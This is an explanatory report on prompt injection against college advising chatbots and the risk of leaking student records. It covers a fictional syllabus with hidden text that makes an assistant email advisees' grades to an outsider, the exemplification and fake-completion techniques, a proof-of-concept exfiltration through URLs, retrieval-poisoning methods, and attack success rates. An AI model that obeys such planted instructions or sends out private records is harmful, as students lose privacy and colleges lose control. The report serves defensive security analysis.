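# Prompt injection and student data leaks in AI advising assistants

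## What an advising assistant is and what it can reach

An advising assistant is a chatbot, built on a language model, that helps college students or their advisors with courses, degree requirements, registration, financial aid and support services. A language model is a program that produces text in reply to whatever text it receives. On its own, it has no information about a particular student's grades or unpaid bills. To make it useful for advising, a college connects it to college documents and, increasingly, to the databases that hold student records.

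Those connections create the security problem. Someone who can put text in front of the model may be able to make it follow instructions that its operator or user did not intend, which security researchers call prompt injection. The possible harm depends on what the assistant can look up and what it can change, and both vary widely between campuses.

Advising chatbots are already common. The 23 colleges of the Virginia Community College System serve nearly 125,000 chatbot users a year, according to the EDUCAUSE conference abstract *Leveraging Our Institution's AI Chatbot to Promote Self-Advising and Pathway Exploration* (2025), and many of those sessions are quick answers to short questions. Vendors in 2026 are selling software that does more. In October, Pathify, whose campus portal more than 300 institutions use, announced an agent that completes tasks across campus systems from inside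 the conversation (press release, *Pathify Redefines Campus AI with Next-Generation AI Agent*, EdTech Chronicle, 2026). Mark McConahay (2026) reported the same shift to college registrars in *Why Interoperability Still Matters in the Age of Agentic AI*, after the annual conference of Ellucian, a large maker of student record systems, where people discussed software that carries out multi-step tasks without a staff member starting it.

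### How the assistant answers one question

Suppose a student types, "Why do I have a hold on my account?" A hold blocks the student from doing things like registering or ordering a transcript until a problem is resolved.

The software has to identify who is asking. Santa Ana College in California has a chatbot from the vendor Ocelot on its public website, and it asks users to log in when they ask about a personal record. Santa Ana College's *Ocelot* (2025) lists several dozen questions that trigger this request, including the one about holds. In a sound design, the login alone determines whose record the software will fetch, regardless of what the student types afterwards.

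Next the software assembles the context, which is all the text the model will get for this one answer. The context begins with operator instructions, which the college or the vendor wrote in advance to specify which topics to cover, what tone to take, and when to send the student to a human. The conversation so far comes next. The model usually runs on another company's servers. EAB sells Navigate360, a widely used advising platform, and its *Navigate360 FAQ* (2025) describes how the software sends text to the model provider and gets text back in "stateless" transactions. The model keeps nothing from one exchange to the next, so the software must resend anything the model should take into account.

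The next step is retrieval, in which the software searches a store of documents for passages that bear on the question and copies them into the context. In EAB's product, the college fills that store with handbooks, calendars and pages from its .edu website, which the software collects again every two weeks. The University of Michigan's *U-M Maizey GPT* similarly indexes a course's announcements, assignments, files, modules and pages. For the student with the hold, retrieval might find the registrar's page on how to clear one.

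That page doesn't show whether this student has a hold, or which kind. To find out, the assistant needs a tool call. The model writes a request in a fixed format, other software carries it out, and the result goes into the context as more text. Ocelot's *Understanding Student Information System (SIS) Webhooks* lists such lookups. One of them, hold_status, fetches the student's holds and can sort them into registration, transcript, graduation, grades and financial aid holds. Ocelot ties each lookup to a set of expected questions and supplies a default reply with blanks to fill. Newer assistants let the model choose the lookup and word the reply. This lets them handle far more questions, but it also means that other people's text can influence what the model chooses to fetch.

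A tool call can also make changes, such as adding a task, booking an appointment or sending a message. The model sends requests to other software rather than accessing the database itself, and that software acts with whatever permissions the college has given it. Those permissions limit what a successful attack can do.

Finally, the model writes an answer from everything in the context, and the student reads it. McConahay describes the new agents in record systems as deterministic, meaning the same input always produces the same output. That may be true of the workflow that runs once someone has picked it, but it poorly describes the language model that interprets the request. EAB tells its customers that it cannot guarantee its bot will never produce unexpected results.

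### Where colleges keep student data

Information about a student is spread across what McConahay calls a "constellation" of systems, each holding only part of the student's academic history. Four of these systems matter most here.

The student information system is the official record of enrolment, grades, holds, aid and personal details. Banner, Colleague and PeopleSoft are common products. In the system described in Xavier University's *Workday Student*, for example, students register, check aid and pay bills, and faculty enter and change grades. Ocelot's catalogue lists lookups that let a chatbot retrieve a student's academic standing, account balance, last 60 days of payments, aid status, and whether the student counts as a dependent on the federal aid application. One lookup returns the days and times of a student's classes and another returns the building and room, so together they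 show where the student should be during each class.

The learning management system, such as Canvas or Brightspace, holds course syllabi, assignments, submissions, quiz scores and announcements. Instructors and students write most of its text.

Colleges borrowed the customer-relationship database from sales departments and use it to track every contact with a student: appointments, advising notes, alerts that the student is struggling, and messages sent. An advisor's free-text note about why a student stopped coming to class may be more sensitive than any grade. Examples of these databases include Navigate360 and Salesforce's *Education Cloud for Student Success*, which merges course, admissions and other data into a single student record and adds wellbeing check-ins and watchlists.

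The last source is the advisor's mailbox, where students explain their circumstances, attach documents and ask for exceptions. According to the University at Buffalo's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Premium*, the paid version of Microsoft's assistant can search email, calendar, Teams chats and shared files, within the permissions the user already has. The cheaper version, which has a nearly identical name, can analyse a file the user opens or uploads but cannot reach email, chats or shared files, according to Cal Poly's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat*. To know its exposure, a college has to find out which version its advisors have.

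### Public question-and-answer bots

The simplest deployment answers general questions for anyone who visits the website. Utah Valley University puts a chatbot called Wilson on every page of its site. Wilson draws on university resources and, in selected Canvas courses, on course materials too. The university states that Wilson has no access to grades, private files or tests. EAB sells a similar bot that a college can place on its admissions or financial aid pages. As of August 2025, that bot could not log a student in to anything, and each of EAB's agents has its own document store, which the college controls.

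A bot of this type can still require a login. Lone Star College's *Meet Ellis C., myLoneStar's AI Chatbot* describes an advising assistant inside the student portal that has handled more than 70,000 conversations. It searches approved college documents and passes personal questions on to staff. Ellis C. can explain how holds work in general, but the college does not describe any connection to the record of the student asking. Lone Star is considering more personalised responses, which would move Ellis C. into the next group.

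These bots read public or semi-public text and change nothing. An attacker might get one to give an embarrassing or false answer, or to repeat a document that somebody loaded by mistake.

### Assistants for a logged-in student

The second kind of deployment answers from the student's own record. After a student logs in, Santa Ana's chatbot will give their ID number, grade point average, final grades, holds, aid amount and the reason for academic probation. The University of Cincinnati's *Virtual Assistant* connects to Catalyst, the university's student information system, to answer questions about aid, bills, registration and holds.

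Some colleges give the assistant read-only access. According to the student guide to the University of Dayton's *Canvas Concierge*, a pilot that in August 2026 covered students in one accounting course, each student authorises a connection to Canvas once. The Concierge can then report grades, due dates and syllabus policies on late work. It cannot submit assignments, email professors, register anyone for a course or see other students' information. Because each student connects a personal Canvas account, Canvas's own permissions probably enforce that last limit, and such permissions are much more reliable than an instruction telling the model not to reveal the information.

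Ask Wolfie, at the University of Nevada, Reno, falls between the two types. Nevada Today's *University Student Services unveils new AI virtual guide* (2026) dates its launch to this fall semester. The assistant answers mostly from the university website, and students can reach it by text message, phone call or email. For details such as registered classes or housing, students sign in and choose whether to share the information. Ask Wolfie cannot book appointments or change academic records.

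Other assistants can also take actions. *From 10 p.m. Questions to Graduation Plans* (Poag and Vega, 2026) describes a portal assistant that connects to the student information system, the learning management system, housing and financial aid. Charlie Poag directs IT at Coker University, and Andrea Vega works for a software vendor. The assistant loads the student's details at login, before the student types anything, and requires the student's explicit approval before any action. Pathify makes a looser promise of human confirmation "for actions where accuracy is critical", which leaves open how many actions go through without it.

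The text an advising assistant reads matters as well as the actions it can take. The University of Michigan's *MiMaizey In Depth* describes a student assistant that now has web search in addition to course materials and the campus directory. Web search brings in text written by people with no tie to the university.

### Assistants for staff

Advisors need access to many students' information, and so do the assistants that colleges give them. With the agent in the University System of New Hampshire's *EAB Navigate360*, a staff member can name a student and ask for their current grade point average, whether anyone ever marked them "at risk", the interests mentioned in past appointment summaries, and whether they received a particular message. The agent can also add a to-do item about the student. Salesforce's equivalent gives the advisor a summary of the student and can automate next steps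 such as opening a case.

Staff assistants also accept documents. EAB's February release notes, *Navigate360 Staff Platform* (2026), introduce a Meeting Summary Assistant that transcribes a live conversation, condenses pasted notes, or summarises an uploaded plain text, Word, PDF or Markdown file. The result appears in a text box in the advising record, where staff can edit it before saving. EAB recommends that they always review it. Salesforce's *AI agents for education* describes a transfer credit agent that simplifies transcript uploads and lets staff review the documents in one place.

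In these examples, a person starts the work. CollegeVine, the company that built Ask Wolfie with the university in Reno, also offers agents that start without a request when an event occurs, such as an incoming message. These agents read transcripts and submitted documents, then notify staff or set follow-ups.

An advisor can use AI without giving it access to student records. BYU-Idaho's *Using AI to Make Academic Advising More Personal* (2026) profiles an advisor who asks each student's permission, shares her screen, and types in the student's interests and career goals to get suggestions for majors and courses. The university says the tool uses no personal identifying information. A malicious document could still distort the tool's suggestions, but it could not use the tool to steal student records.

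### Two kinds of injection, and three conditions for theft

Prompt injection can be direct or indirect. In direct injection, the person using the chatbot types the injected instructions. In indirect injection, the instructions are in content that the assistant reads for a user, such as an email or a document, and that user is usually the victim. Both work because a language model cannot reliably distinguish its operator's instructions from instructions elsewhere in its context. If an injection sends data to someone who is not entitled to it, the result is called data exfiltration.

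The software developer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with an older attack on databases. He uses it only for attacks that depend on mixing trusted and untrusted text. When a user talks a chatbot into saying something embarrassing, he calls it "jailbreaking". The distinction matters because a college that considers only jailbreaking may conclude that it has little to lose.

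Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, also set out the most useful test of whether an assistant is open to theft. He named three capabilities that are dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally that could carry the data off. If all three are present, an attacker can plant text that makes the assistant fetch the data and send it out. Take any one away and this kind of theft fails. Applied to the three deployments, the test gives roughly this:

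| Deployment | Private data | Untrusted content | A way to send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public question-and-answer bot | No, if the college loads only public documents | Yes: whatever visitors type | Little to send |
| Assistant for a logged-in student | Yes: one student's record | Often: course files, sometimes the web | Varies: links, images, messages |
| Assistant for staff | Yes: many students' records | Yes: uploads, email, students' messages | Often: email, messages, links |

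The last column is the hardest to fill in from a product description. Willison counts any request to an outside web address as meeting the third condition, including one that loads an image, and even counts a link that the user might click. An assistant that its college calls read-only can therefore still meet this condition if its chat window will display links or images from anywhere. When the attacker is the user, the assistant's reply already delivers the data to them, so the only remaining question is whether the assistant can fetch records that this user has no right to see.

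Willison lists seventeen cases, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to Microsoft 365 Copilot in June 2025, in which researchers demonstrated this kind of theft against real products. Vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route for sending data out. None of the cases involves a product made for advising, so the argument applies to Navigate360 or the Canvas Concierge only because their designs are similar. It applies directly to an advisor who uses Copilot on a college mailbox. The test also covers only theft. Injected text that made an assistant drop a student from a course would not need private data or a way to send anything out.

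### Who might attack

The most likely attacker on a campus is a curious student who already has a login, can try many phrasings, and may want a classmate's grades or a former partner's timetable. Direct injection gains the student very little if the assistant can fetch only that student's own record. The student could gain much more by putting instructions in uploaded documents or messages that a staff assistant will later read.

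An outsider needs only an advisor's email address to get a message to an assistant that reads the advisor's mailbox, and colleges commonly publish those addresses. As Willison puts it, "An attacker can literally email your LLM" (large language model). In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (2025), Willison describes an attack that researchers demonstrated on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which began with such an email.

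An identity thief wants records on many people. One student's grades are worth little to a stranger, but the names, addresses, phone numbers, student numbers and aid details of several thousand people can be used for fraud. That makes the staff assistant the obvious target. The thief could get a document to it through an application form or a transfer-credit upload, without breaking into anything.

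### The transfer student's syllabus

In a fictional example, a college advisor is responsible for a few hundred students. The college has given its advisors a staff-type assistant that can open files attached to a student's profile, look up the grades of anyone on the advisor's list, and send email from the advisor's account.

A transfer student wants credit for a chemistry course taken elsewhere and uploads the syllabus as a PDF. The advisor has a dozen of these to review before lunch and asks the assistant to summarise it. The advisor sees an ordinary syllabus with weekly topics, a textbook and a grading scale. The file also contains hidden text instructing any software that opens it to send the grades of the advisor's other students to an address outside the college.

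EAB's Meeting Summary Assistant accepts this kind of file, but its release notes describe only a summary in a text box, with no way to look up grades or send messages. The invented assistant combines summarizing with those two functions, which are already sold separately. Its private data are the grades, which are education records under FERPA, the US federal privacy law. The syllabus is the untrusted content, and the grades could leave through the advisor's email account.

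## Why a language model follows instructions hidden in what it reads

When the advisor asks for a summary of the transfer student's syllabus, the text of the PDF goes into the context along with the operator instructions and the advisor's request. The software turns all of this into one long sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words that the model handles as numbers. The model calculates which token is likely to come next, adds one to the end, and repeats this until it has written a summary or a tool call.

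The hidden lines in the syllabus are tokens in the same sequence as the weekly topics around them, and the model runs the same calculation on both. Nothing in that calculation ensures that the model follows instructions only from the college's text. When the model in the example reaches the end of the syllabus and starts writing a request for the other advisees' grades, it is still working normally, continuing the text in a way that its training left possible.

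### Labels without a boundary

The software uses special tokens to mark where the operator's instructions, the user's turn and a tool result each begin. These role markers affect what the model does. *When Context Gets Root* (2026), a paper on how text gains authority inside the software that surrounds a model, cites two attacks as evidence. ChatInject puts forged role markers inside a tool result so that the result seems to come from a more privileged source, which would be pointless if models ignored the markers. Phantom creates similar confusion in retrieved documents.

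The same attacks show that a model can get the label wrong. The label depends on the marker and everything else in the context, including layout, tone and the text's apparent purpose, so enough misleading evidence can outweigh the marker. A login check is more reliable because it doesn't depend on how a message is worded.

### The comparison with SQL injection

Databases once had a problem that looks similar, and programmers solved it. Most software sends commands to a database in a language called SQL. Suppose a registrar's web page asks for a student's surname, and the software pastes the visitor's entry directly into an SQL command. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a surname can change what the command does, and may be able to read or alter the whole database. This attack is called SQL injection, and prompt injection is named after it.

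A parameterised query prevents SQL injection. The programmer writes the command with an empty slot in it, and the database works out the command's structure separately from whatever fills the slot. It treats the contents of the slot only as a value to look up. If a visitor types SQL into the surname box, the database searches for a student whose surname is that text and finds nobody.

David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, argues that it is dangerous to expect a similar cure for prompt injection. In SQL, an instruction is something the database engine does, while data is something it stores or uses in a query. The engine processes the two differently, so a boundary can be put between them. Inside a language model "there is only ever 'next token'", so there is no separate slot for the syllabus.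 Marking the untrusted text, or training the model to favour real instructions, tries to add a distinction that the underlying technology doesn't have. David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, thinks it quite possible that prompt injection will never be fully mitigated in the way that parameterised queries mitigate SQL injection.

He prefers another comparison, with the "confused deputy", a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its own privileges on their behalf. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls a language model "inherently confusable". Designers should therefore work out the worst thing an attacker could do with direct access to the assistant's tools and treat that as the possible damage. In the syllabus case, a stranger could at worst gain the advisor's access to grades and email. He suggests that a system that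 can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

By his account, people first described SQL injection in the 1990s, attacks peaked around 2010, and it took a decade of breaches to produce better habits. He expects something similar if organisations build language models into most of their software without planning for prompt injection, and colleges are now building these models into their own software.

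The argument shows that a model isn't guaranteed to ignore hidden instructions, but a college can't use it to predict how often attacks will work. Even a model that resisted every injection ever tried would generate text one token at a time. With good enough training, the most likely text after a syllabus containing hidden instructions would be an honest summary. The argument also covers only what happens inside the model, so it doesn't rule out designs that impose a boundary from outside.

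### Training models to rank instructions by source

Developers try to make the honest summary the likely continuation by training models to rank instructions by their source. This ranking is usually called the instruction hierarchy. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) gives the usual order as operator instructions, then the user's, then the output of tools. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one from the higher-ranked source.

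*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the method to Wallace and colleagues, who applied it in 2024 to GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. They created artificial conversations in which instructions from different sources conflicted, then trained the model in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, a model is trained to reproduce correct responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, it produces its own responses and the training process rewards the better ones. Both stages adjust the numbers inside the model so that it is more likely to obey the right source.

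Researchers have since tried giving the model a signal with each token to show which segment the token came from, and the 2026 paper increases the number of ranks from three to five. *IH-Challenge* (2026) is a dataset for training the most advanced models in the same skill. Models also learn some of the ranking without being deliberately trained to. *When Context Gets Root* explains that much modern training text consists of conversations with role labels, in which the model almost always obeys the operator's instructions, so a model that learns the statistics of those conversations also learns the ranking.

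Training a model to resist these attacks lowers their success rate, but probably not to zero, because the training covers a finite set of examples and an attacker can look for wording unlike any of them.

The model also can't disregard the low-ranked text. It has to read the syllabus closely to summarise it, and a syllabus is full of instructions, such as to hand in the lab report by Friday or to email the instructor before missing an exam. The model must distinguish instructions meant for students from instructions aimed at the model, using only the meaning of the text and its labels.

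According to *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), the instruction hierarchy allows a model to follow lower-priority text as long as it doesn't conflict with the privileged instructions. Read literally, this means that if an advisor asks for a summary of a document, the model may also obey an instruction in the document to send an email, since sending it doesn't contradict the advisor's request. The operator can add a rule against this, or a developer can train the model to obey nothing it finds in a document. But stricter training makes the assistant less useful when an advisor wants it to take instructions from a document, as in "do what the registrar's email asks."

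### An attack that turns the conversation into an example

*An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection* (Yang, Na and Choi, May 2026) shows how much a change of wording can achieve. It tested attackers who control only a web page that the victim asks a chatbot to summarise. They have no access to the model's internal workings or the operator's instructions.

Yang and colleagues' technique, exemplification, exploits language models' useful tendency to copy patterns from examples. People often show a model a worked example or two before giving it the real task. The attacker's page starts with ordinary content, then recasts everything so far, including the victim's own request, as one of those examples. The attacker's task comes next and looks like the real one. Yang and colleagues compared this with fake completion, an older technique that Willison described in 2022.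 It inserts text suggesting that the model has already finished the user's task and can take on another.

On a chatbot running ChatGPT 5.3, exemplification succeeded in 121 of 168 attempts (72%), while fake completion succeeded in 4 of 136 (3%). The gap is far too wide to be due to small samples. But the trials within each group were nearly identical, because the researchers changed only part of the web address between trials. The 72% therefore measures how reliably one carefully written text works against one model, not how often injection attacks succeed in general.

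They also tried a complete theft on the deployed ChatGPT service, using ChatGPT 5.2 and an invented birthday as the private data. A user asked for a summary of a page with hidden text. Chatbots often refuse a plain request to leak personal information, so the hidden text sent the chatbot to a second page designed to overcome that refusal. The chatbot then opened a web address with the birthday written into it. The researchers' server logged three requests in five seconds, and the last contained the birthday.

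This was a proof of concept, and Yang and colleagues report no success rate for the whole chain. They acknowledge that all the prompts were in Korean, that small differences in tone affected the results, and that the full theft depends on how well the second page works. OpenAI has since released its GPT-6 models, and the 72% may not hold for them.

Having to predict what the user will ask would normally limit an attacker most, but it isn't much of an obstacle on a campus. An advisor who opens a transfer syllabus will nearly always want a summary or a judgement about credit, and a product with a "summarise" button may send the same request every time.

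### How often current models fail

Success rates for injection attacks on the newest models run from almost nothing to more than nine in ten, depending on the model, the attack and the number of tries, so a figure without those details is close to useless. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that OpenAI's October scores for GPT-6 Sol were 99.99% robustness against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection, which means that 2.87% of indirect attacks got through. If the two sets of attacks were equally hard, the scores suggest that an attack is nearly 300 times as likely to succeed through a document as through the chat box. Without details of the test, the indirect score can't be compared with results from tests that allow ten or 200 tries.

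The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1. A system card reports a developer's tests of a new model. One of the tests is a benchmark of 1,804 attacks that worked across several AI models, selected by Gray Swan, a security firm that holds public competitions in attacking such models. For other tests, Gray Swan trained an automated attacker, Shade, on the same scenarios it would later face. Shade's attacks are adaptive, meaning they are designed or tuned for the target.

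In *FrontierBreach*, an independent test from November 2026, the security company PromptArmor planted attacks in realistic office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. It modelled the attacks on ones it had found in real products. The table shows all these results for indirect injection. The Claude Fable 5.1 rows are for the model without Anthropic's filters against prompt injection.

| Test | Model | Attempts | Attack success rate |
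|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Gray Swan benchmark, reused attacks | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Same | Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 | 1.0% |
| Same | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 15 | 9.2% |
| Anthropic: web browsing, attacks developed on an older Claude model | Claude Fable 5.1 | 10 per scenario | 2.64% of attempts; 10 of 110 scenarios |
| Anthropic: operating a computer screen, Shade | Claude Fable 5.1 | 200 per scenario | 0.07% of attempts; 2 of 14 scenarios |
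| Anthropic: coding, Shade | Claude Fable 5.1 | 200 per scenario | 9.26% of attempts; 31 of 40 scenarios |
| Anthropic: coding, stronger Shade | Claude Fable 5.1 | 200 per scenario | 56.87% of attempts; 38 of 40 scenarios |
| PromptArmor: office tasks | Gemini 4 Carbon | 5 | 2.4% (± 2.2) |
| Same | GPT-6 Astra | 5 | 7.6% (± 3.8) |
| Same | Claude Fable 5.2 | 5 | 10.0% (± 4.2) |
| Same | Grok 4.5 | 5 | 91.4% (± 4.0) |

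A switch between models explains the coding results. When a filter for hacking-related requests blocks Fable 5.1 from answering, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. In the stronger coding test, about 64% of requests went to the older model, and every successful attack came through it. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly led to one. A college may therefore know which model its vendor advertises but not which one is reading a given syllabus.

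Coding is very different from advising, where an assistant mostly looks things up and sends messages. The tool-use scenarios in the Gray Swan benchmark are its closest match to advising, and Anthropic reports a 0.0% attack success rate on them for Fable 5.1, even after 15 attempts. PromptArmor reached 10.0% against that model's successor after five attempts, on office work that also resembles an advisor's. Much of the difference probably comes from the attacks, since Gray Swan reused ones from competitions while PromptArmor generated new ones. Both companies also have a commercial interest, since Anthropic sells a model and PromptArmor sells protection from models. None of these tests used an advising product. A college with a leading model should probably assume that a competent attacker's file works somewhere between one time in a thousand and one time in ten. With a weaker model it should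 assume much worse, since attacks succeeded in 34.9% of PromptArmor's test cases across the 21 models it originally tested.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack worked on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios within Anthropic's own software. This is an excellent result, but zero successes in 129 independent scenarios is still compatible with a true success rate of about 2%, and the test covered only the kinds of attack that Anthropic tried. The stronger version of Shade later succeeded against the same model in all 40 coding scenarios when Anthropic turned its injection filters off.

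### What repeated attempts do to a small rate

An attacker needs only one success. If each attempt works with probability p, it fails with probability 1 - p. If attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the next, then k attempts all fail with probability (1 - p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 - (1 - p)^k

If a model follows injected instructions in only 0.5% of attempts, an attacker who tries 200 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, because the chance that all 200 attempts fail is 0.995^200, or about 0.37. At 0.1% per attempt, the attacker's chance over 200 attempts is still 18%.

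Real attempts are not independent, and published success rates are usually lower than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, on another Gray Swan benchmark, attacks on that older model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. The formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and more than 99% for 100. VentureBeat reports a similar pattern for Claude Opus 4.6 when it operated a computer screen without safeguards. The success rate was 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, a level that independent attempts would have reached by the eighth.

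The reason is that some targets are much easier to attack than others. In the weaker of the two Shade coding tests, 9.26% of attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded. If every attempt had had that same chance, attacks would almost certainly have succeeded in all 40 scenarios within 200 tries, but they failed in nine. As an extreme example, suppose the 0.5% average comes from ten assistants, one of which fails on 5% of attempts while the other nine never fail. After 200 attempts on each, the attacker has almost certainly broken into the weak one and none of the others. The chance of a break-in for an assistant picked at random is then about 10%, rather than the 63% the formula gave.

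Learning has the opposite effect. An attacker who studies each failure and rewrites the text has a better chance next time, so p rises with successive attempts. Against Claude Opus 5, the original Shade succeeded in 2.68% of coding attempts. After Gray Swan trained its attacker for longer and on more varied attacks, the rate on the same 40 scenarios was 90.93%. Putting the original 2.68% into the formula would have badly underestimated the better attacker's chance of success on a single attempt.

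Anthropic considers the Shade tests deliberately generous to the attacker, because a real attacker usually doesn't know the details of the target system and risks detection with every attempt. On a campus, a student who uploads 200 syllabuses will attract attention and will learn very little about why an upload failed. David C recommends watching for failed tool calls because they may reveal an attacker who is still refining an attack. However, the student could test the attack privately on a personal account with the same commercial model and upload only the version that works.

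Forty advisors at one college probably have the same assistant, with the same model and operator instructions, so sending them all the same hostile syllabus doesn't produce forty independent attempts. Whether the attack works or fails with the first advisor, the result will probably be the same for many of the others.

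## How hostile text reaches the assistant

An injection can't do anything until it is in the context. Getting it there rarely requires breaking into anything, because colleges already accept text from strangers, and an advising assistant is useful largely because it reads that text so that staff don't have to. These are the main ways in:

| Entry point | Who can write to it | When the assistant reads it | Would a person notice? |
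|---|---|---|---|
| Email to an advisor | Anyone with the address | When a question about the mailbox turns up the message | Only if the advisor opens it, and formatting can hide text |
| Uploaded transcripts and syllabi | Students and applicants | When staff ask about the file, or on arrival if an agent processes uploads | Not if formatting hides the text |
| Inquiry forms | Any visitor to the website | When staff ask about the person, or when an agent handles new entries | Only if someone reads the comments field to the end |
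| Learning-platform posts | Instructors, and students where they can post | When a question about the course retrieves the post | Classmates might, if the text is visible |
| Public web pages | Anyone | When a web search finds the page or a user asks for a summary | Rarely, since the user sees only the answer |
| Calendar invitations | Anyone with the address | When the user asks about upcoming meetings | Only if the user opens the description |
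| Links that pre-fill a prompt | Anyone who can get the user to click | When the user submits the prompt, or at once if it runs by itself | Possibly, since the prompt appears in the chat box |
| Saved memory | The user, or injected text that makes the assistant save something | In later conversations | Only if the user checks the memory settings |

Email is the easiest route for an outsider. Mail filters mainly screen for spam and dangerous links and attachments, so a paragraph of plain English addressed to a chatbot may get through. If the assistant searches the whole mailbox, it can read messages the advisor has never opened, which is how EchoLeak worked. Calendar invitations are similar, and many calendar systems show them before the recipient accepts.

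To upload a file, the attacker has to be a student or applicant, or pose as one. Students handle unofficial transcripts and syllabi themselves and could edit them before uploading, but official transcripts usually go straight from one college to another.

The risk from a learning platform depends on which parts of it the assistant indexes. The University of Michigan's Maizey mostly indexes material that instructors write. An assistant that also indexed discussion boards would read text from every student in the course.

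Hostile text can reach an assistant through the college's own website. Bots such as EAB's collect the site's pages automatically, and these often include club pages, personal pages and event listings that the central office doesn't review. Microsoft warns that an assistant that has learned to treat a site as authoritative may also trust the comments and forum posts on it.

In all the indirect cases, the user has done nothing unusual. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) points out that a defence that inspects only the user's message will therefore miss the attack. A single planted document can affect every user whose question retrieves it.

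### How a planted passage gets retrieved

When an advisor names a file, the assistant reads that file. Most questions don't name one, so the software has to choose among thousands of passages. It typically uses an embedding model, which turns a piece of text into a long list of numbers, such that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software does this in advance for every passage and then for each question as it arrives. It compares the two lists, usually by cosine similarity:

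sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

Here q is the list for the question and d is the list for the document. The top of the fraction multiplies matching entries and adds the results, and the bottom adjusts for the overall size of the numbers. The score runs from -1 to 1. The highest-scoring passages, often the top five, go into the context.

The retrieval score doesn't depend on who wrote a passage or whether it is true. A planted passage is retrieved if it scores higher than the fifth-best legitimate one, and repeating a question is an easy way to resemble it. An attacker targeting students worried about money could start a passage with "How do I appeal the loss of my financial aid?" Once text is retrieved, the model treats it as trustworthy by default, according to *TRIS* (2026), a paper on defending this step. PoisonedRAG, a well-known attack from 2025, used texts with two parts, the first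 to get the text retrieved and the second to steer the answer. *TRIS* reports that five such texts per question produced the attacker's chosen answer more than 90% of the time.

Getting a single text retrieved from a large collection can be hard. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) planted one text per question in 11 standard search collections, the largest with 8.8 million documents. When the text contained only the injected instruction, it never reached the top five results. Repeating the question at the start of the text helped, but on one collection this still worked only about 20% of the time.

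They then searched for better opening words by trial and error. Their program generated 5,000 random strings of about ten tokens, kept the highest-scoring fifth, and made the next batch more like those. After 30 rounds, the best string got the planted text into the top five almost every time on most of the collections. This cost about $0.21 per question using OpenAI's embedding model. Success depended on how closely the genuine documents already matched the question, and the size of the collection made no visible difference.

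This suggests that the safest questions are those the college's own pages answer directly and often, such as when registration opens. Hostile text can probably reach the assistant more easily when the question is unusual, such as whether a particular course from another college counts towards a particular degree.

A mailbox also looks like an easy target. Chang and colleagues planted one message per question among real emails from the energy company Enron, then had an AI agent answer ten common questions about the mailbox. In four of their five set-ups, the planted message only had to repeat the question to rank in the top five results every time, with no specially generated string.

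The model didn't always follow the instructions in a retrieved message. When a single agent based on GPT-4o handled the whole task, it ran the attacker's code in only 2% to 4% of trials. When several agents divided the work, the rate rose to as much as 80%, perhaps because the agent that ran the code had never read the email it came from. GPT-4o is now an old model, so the finding about retrieval will probably hold up longer than these rates.

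The attacker also needs a good guess at which embedding model the target uses. A string made for one small Qwen model reached the top five results only 10% of the time on OpenAI's model. Chang and colleagues didn't test against a reranker, a second model that many systems use to reorder the results after reading the question together with each candidate passage.

In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested how well a reranker blocks text planted in a document collection. With five planted texts per question, an older attack that used explicit instructions succeeded 67.2% of the time without a reranker and 2.4% with one. The reranker had been trained only on harmless text, but it ranked the planted commands too low to reach the model. The researchers then wrote passages that resembled a good encyclopedia entry, stating a false answer confidently in the first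 sentence and staying on the subject. These succeeded 63.0% of the time despite the reranker. Changing about 1% of the characters to raise the reranker's score increased this to 72.2%. With only one planted passage, the attack still succeeded 58.6% of the time on the same collection and 31.6% on another. A defence called TrustRAG reduced the 72.2% to 48.0%, but it made answers about five times slower.

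These passages plant a false answer rather than an instruction. A student who gets the wrong withdrawal deadline may lose money, but no records leak. *ToxicRAG* (2026) disguises its single planted document as an update to existing knowledge, which would be hard to spot on a campus where requirements change every year. An attacker who wants to steal data would probably have to hide the instruction in a passage that answers the question well enough to get past a reranker. Yang, Liang and colleagues didn't test that combination.

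Newer assistants may search several times before they answer. *SoK* (2026), a survey of such systems, notes that each search is another chance to pick up injected text.

### ForcedLeak: an attack through an inquiry form

In September 2025, the security company Noma Security published an attack on Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building AI agents. Noma called it ForcedLeak. It started with Web-to-Lead, a form that lets visitors to a company's website enter their details directly into its customer database. (A "lead" is a potential customer.)

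*ForcedLeak* (Nytro, 2025) reproduces Noma's report, which lists the character limit of each field on the form. The name, company and email fields allowed between 40 and 80 characters, too few for the attack. The description field allowed 42,000, roughly 7,000 words, so Noma put its instructions there, written as a list of questions from the potential customer.

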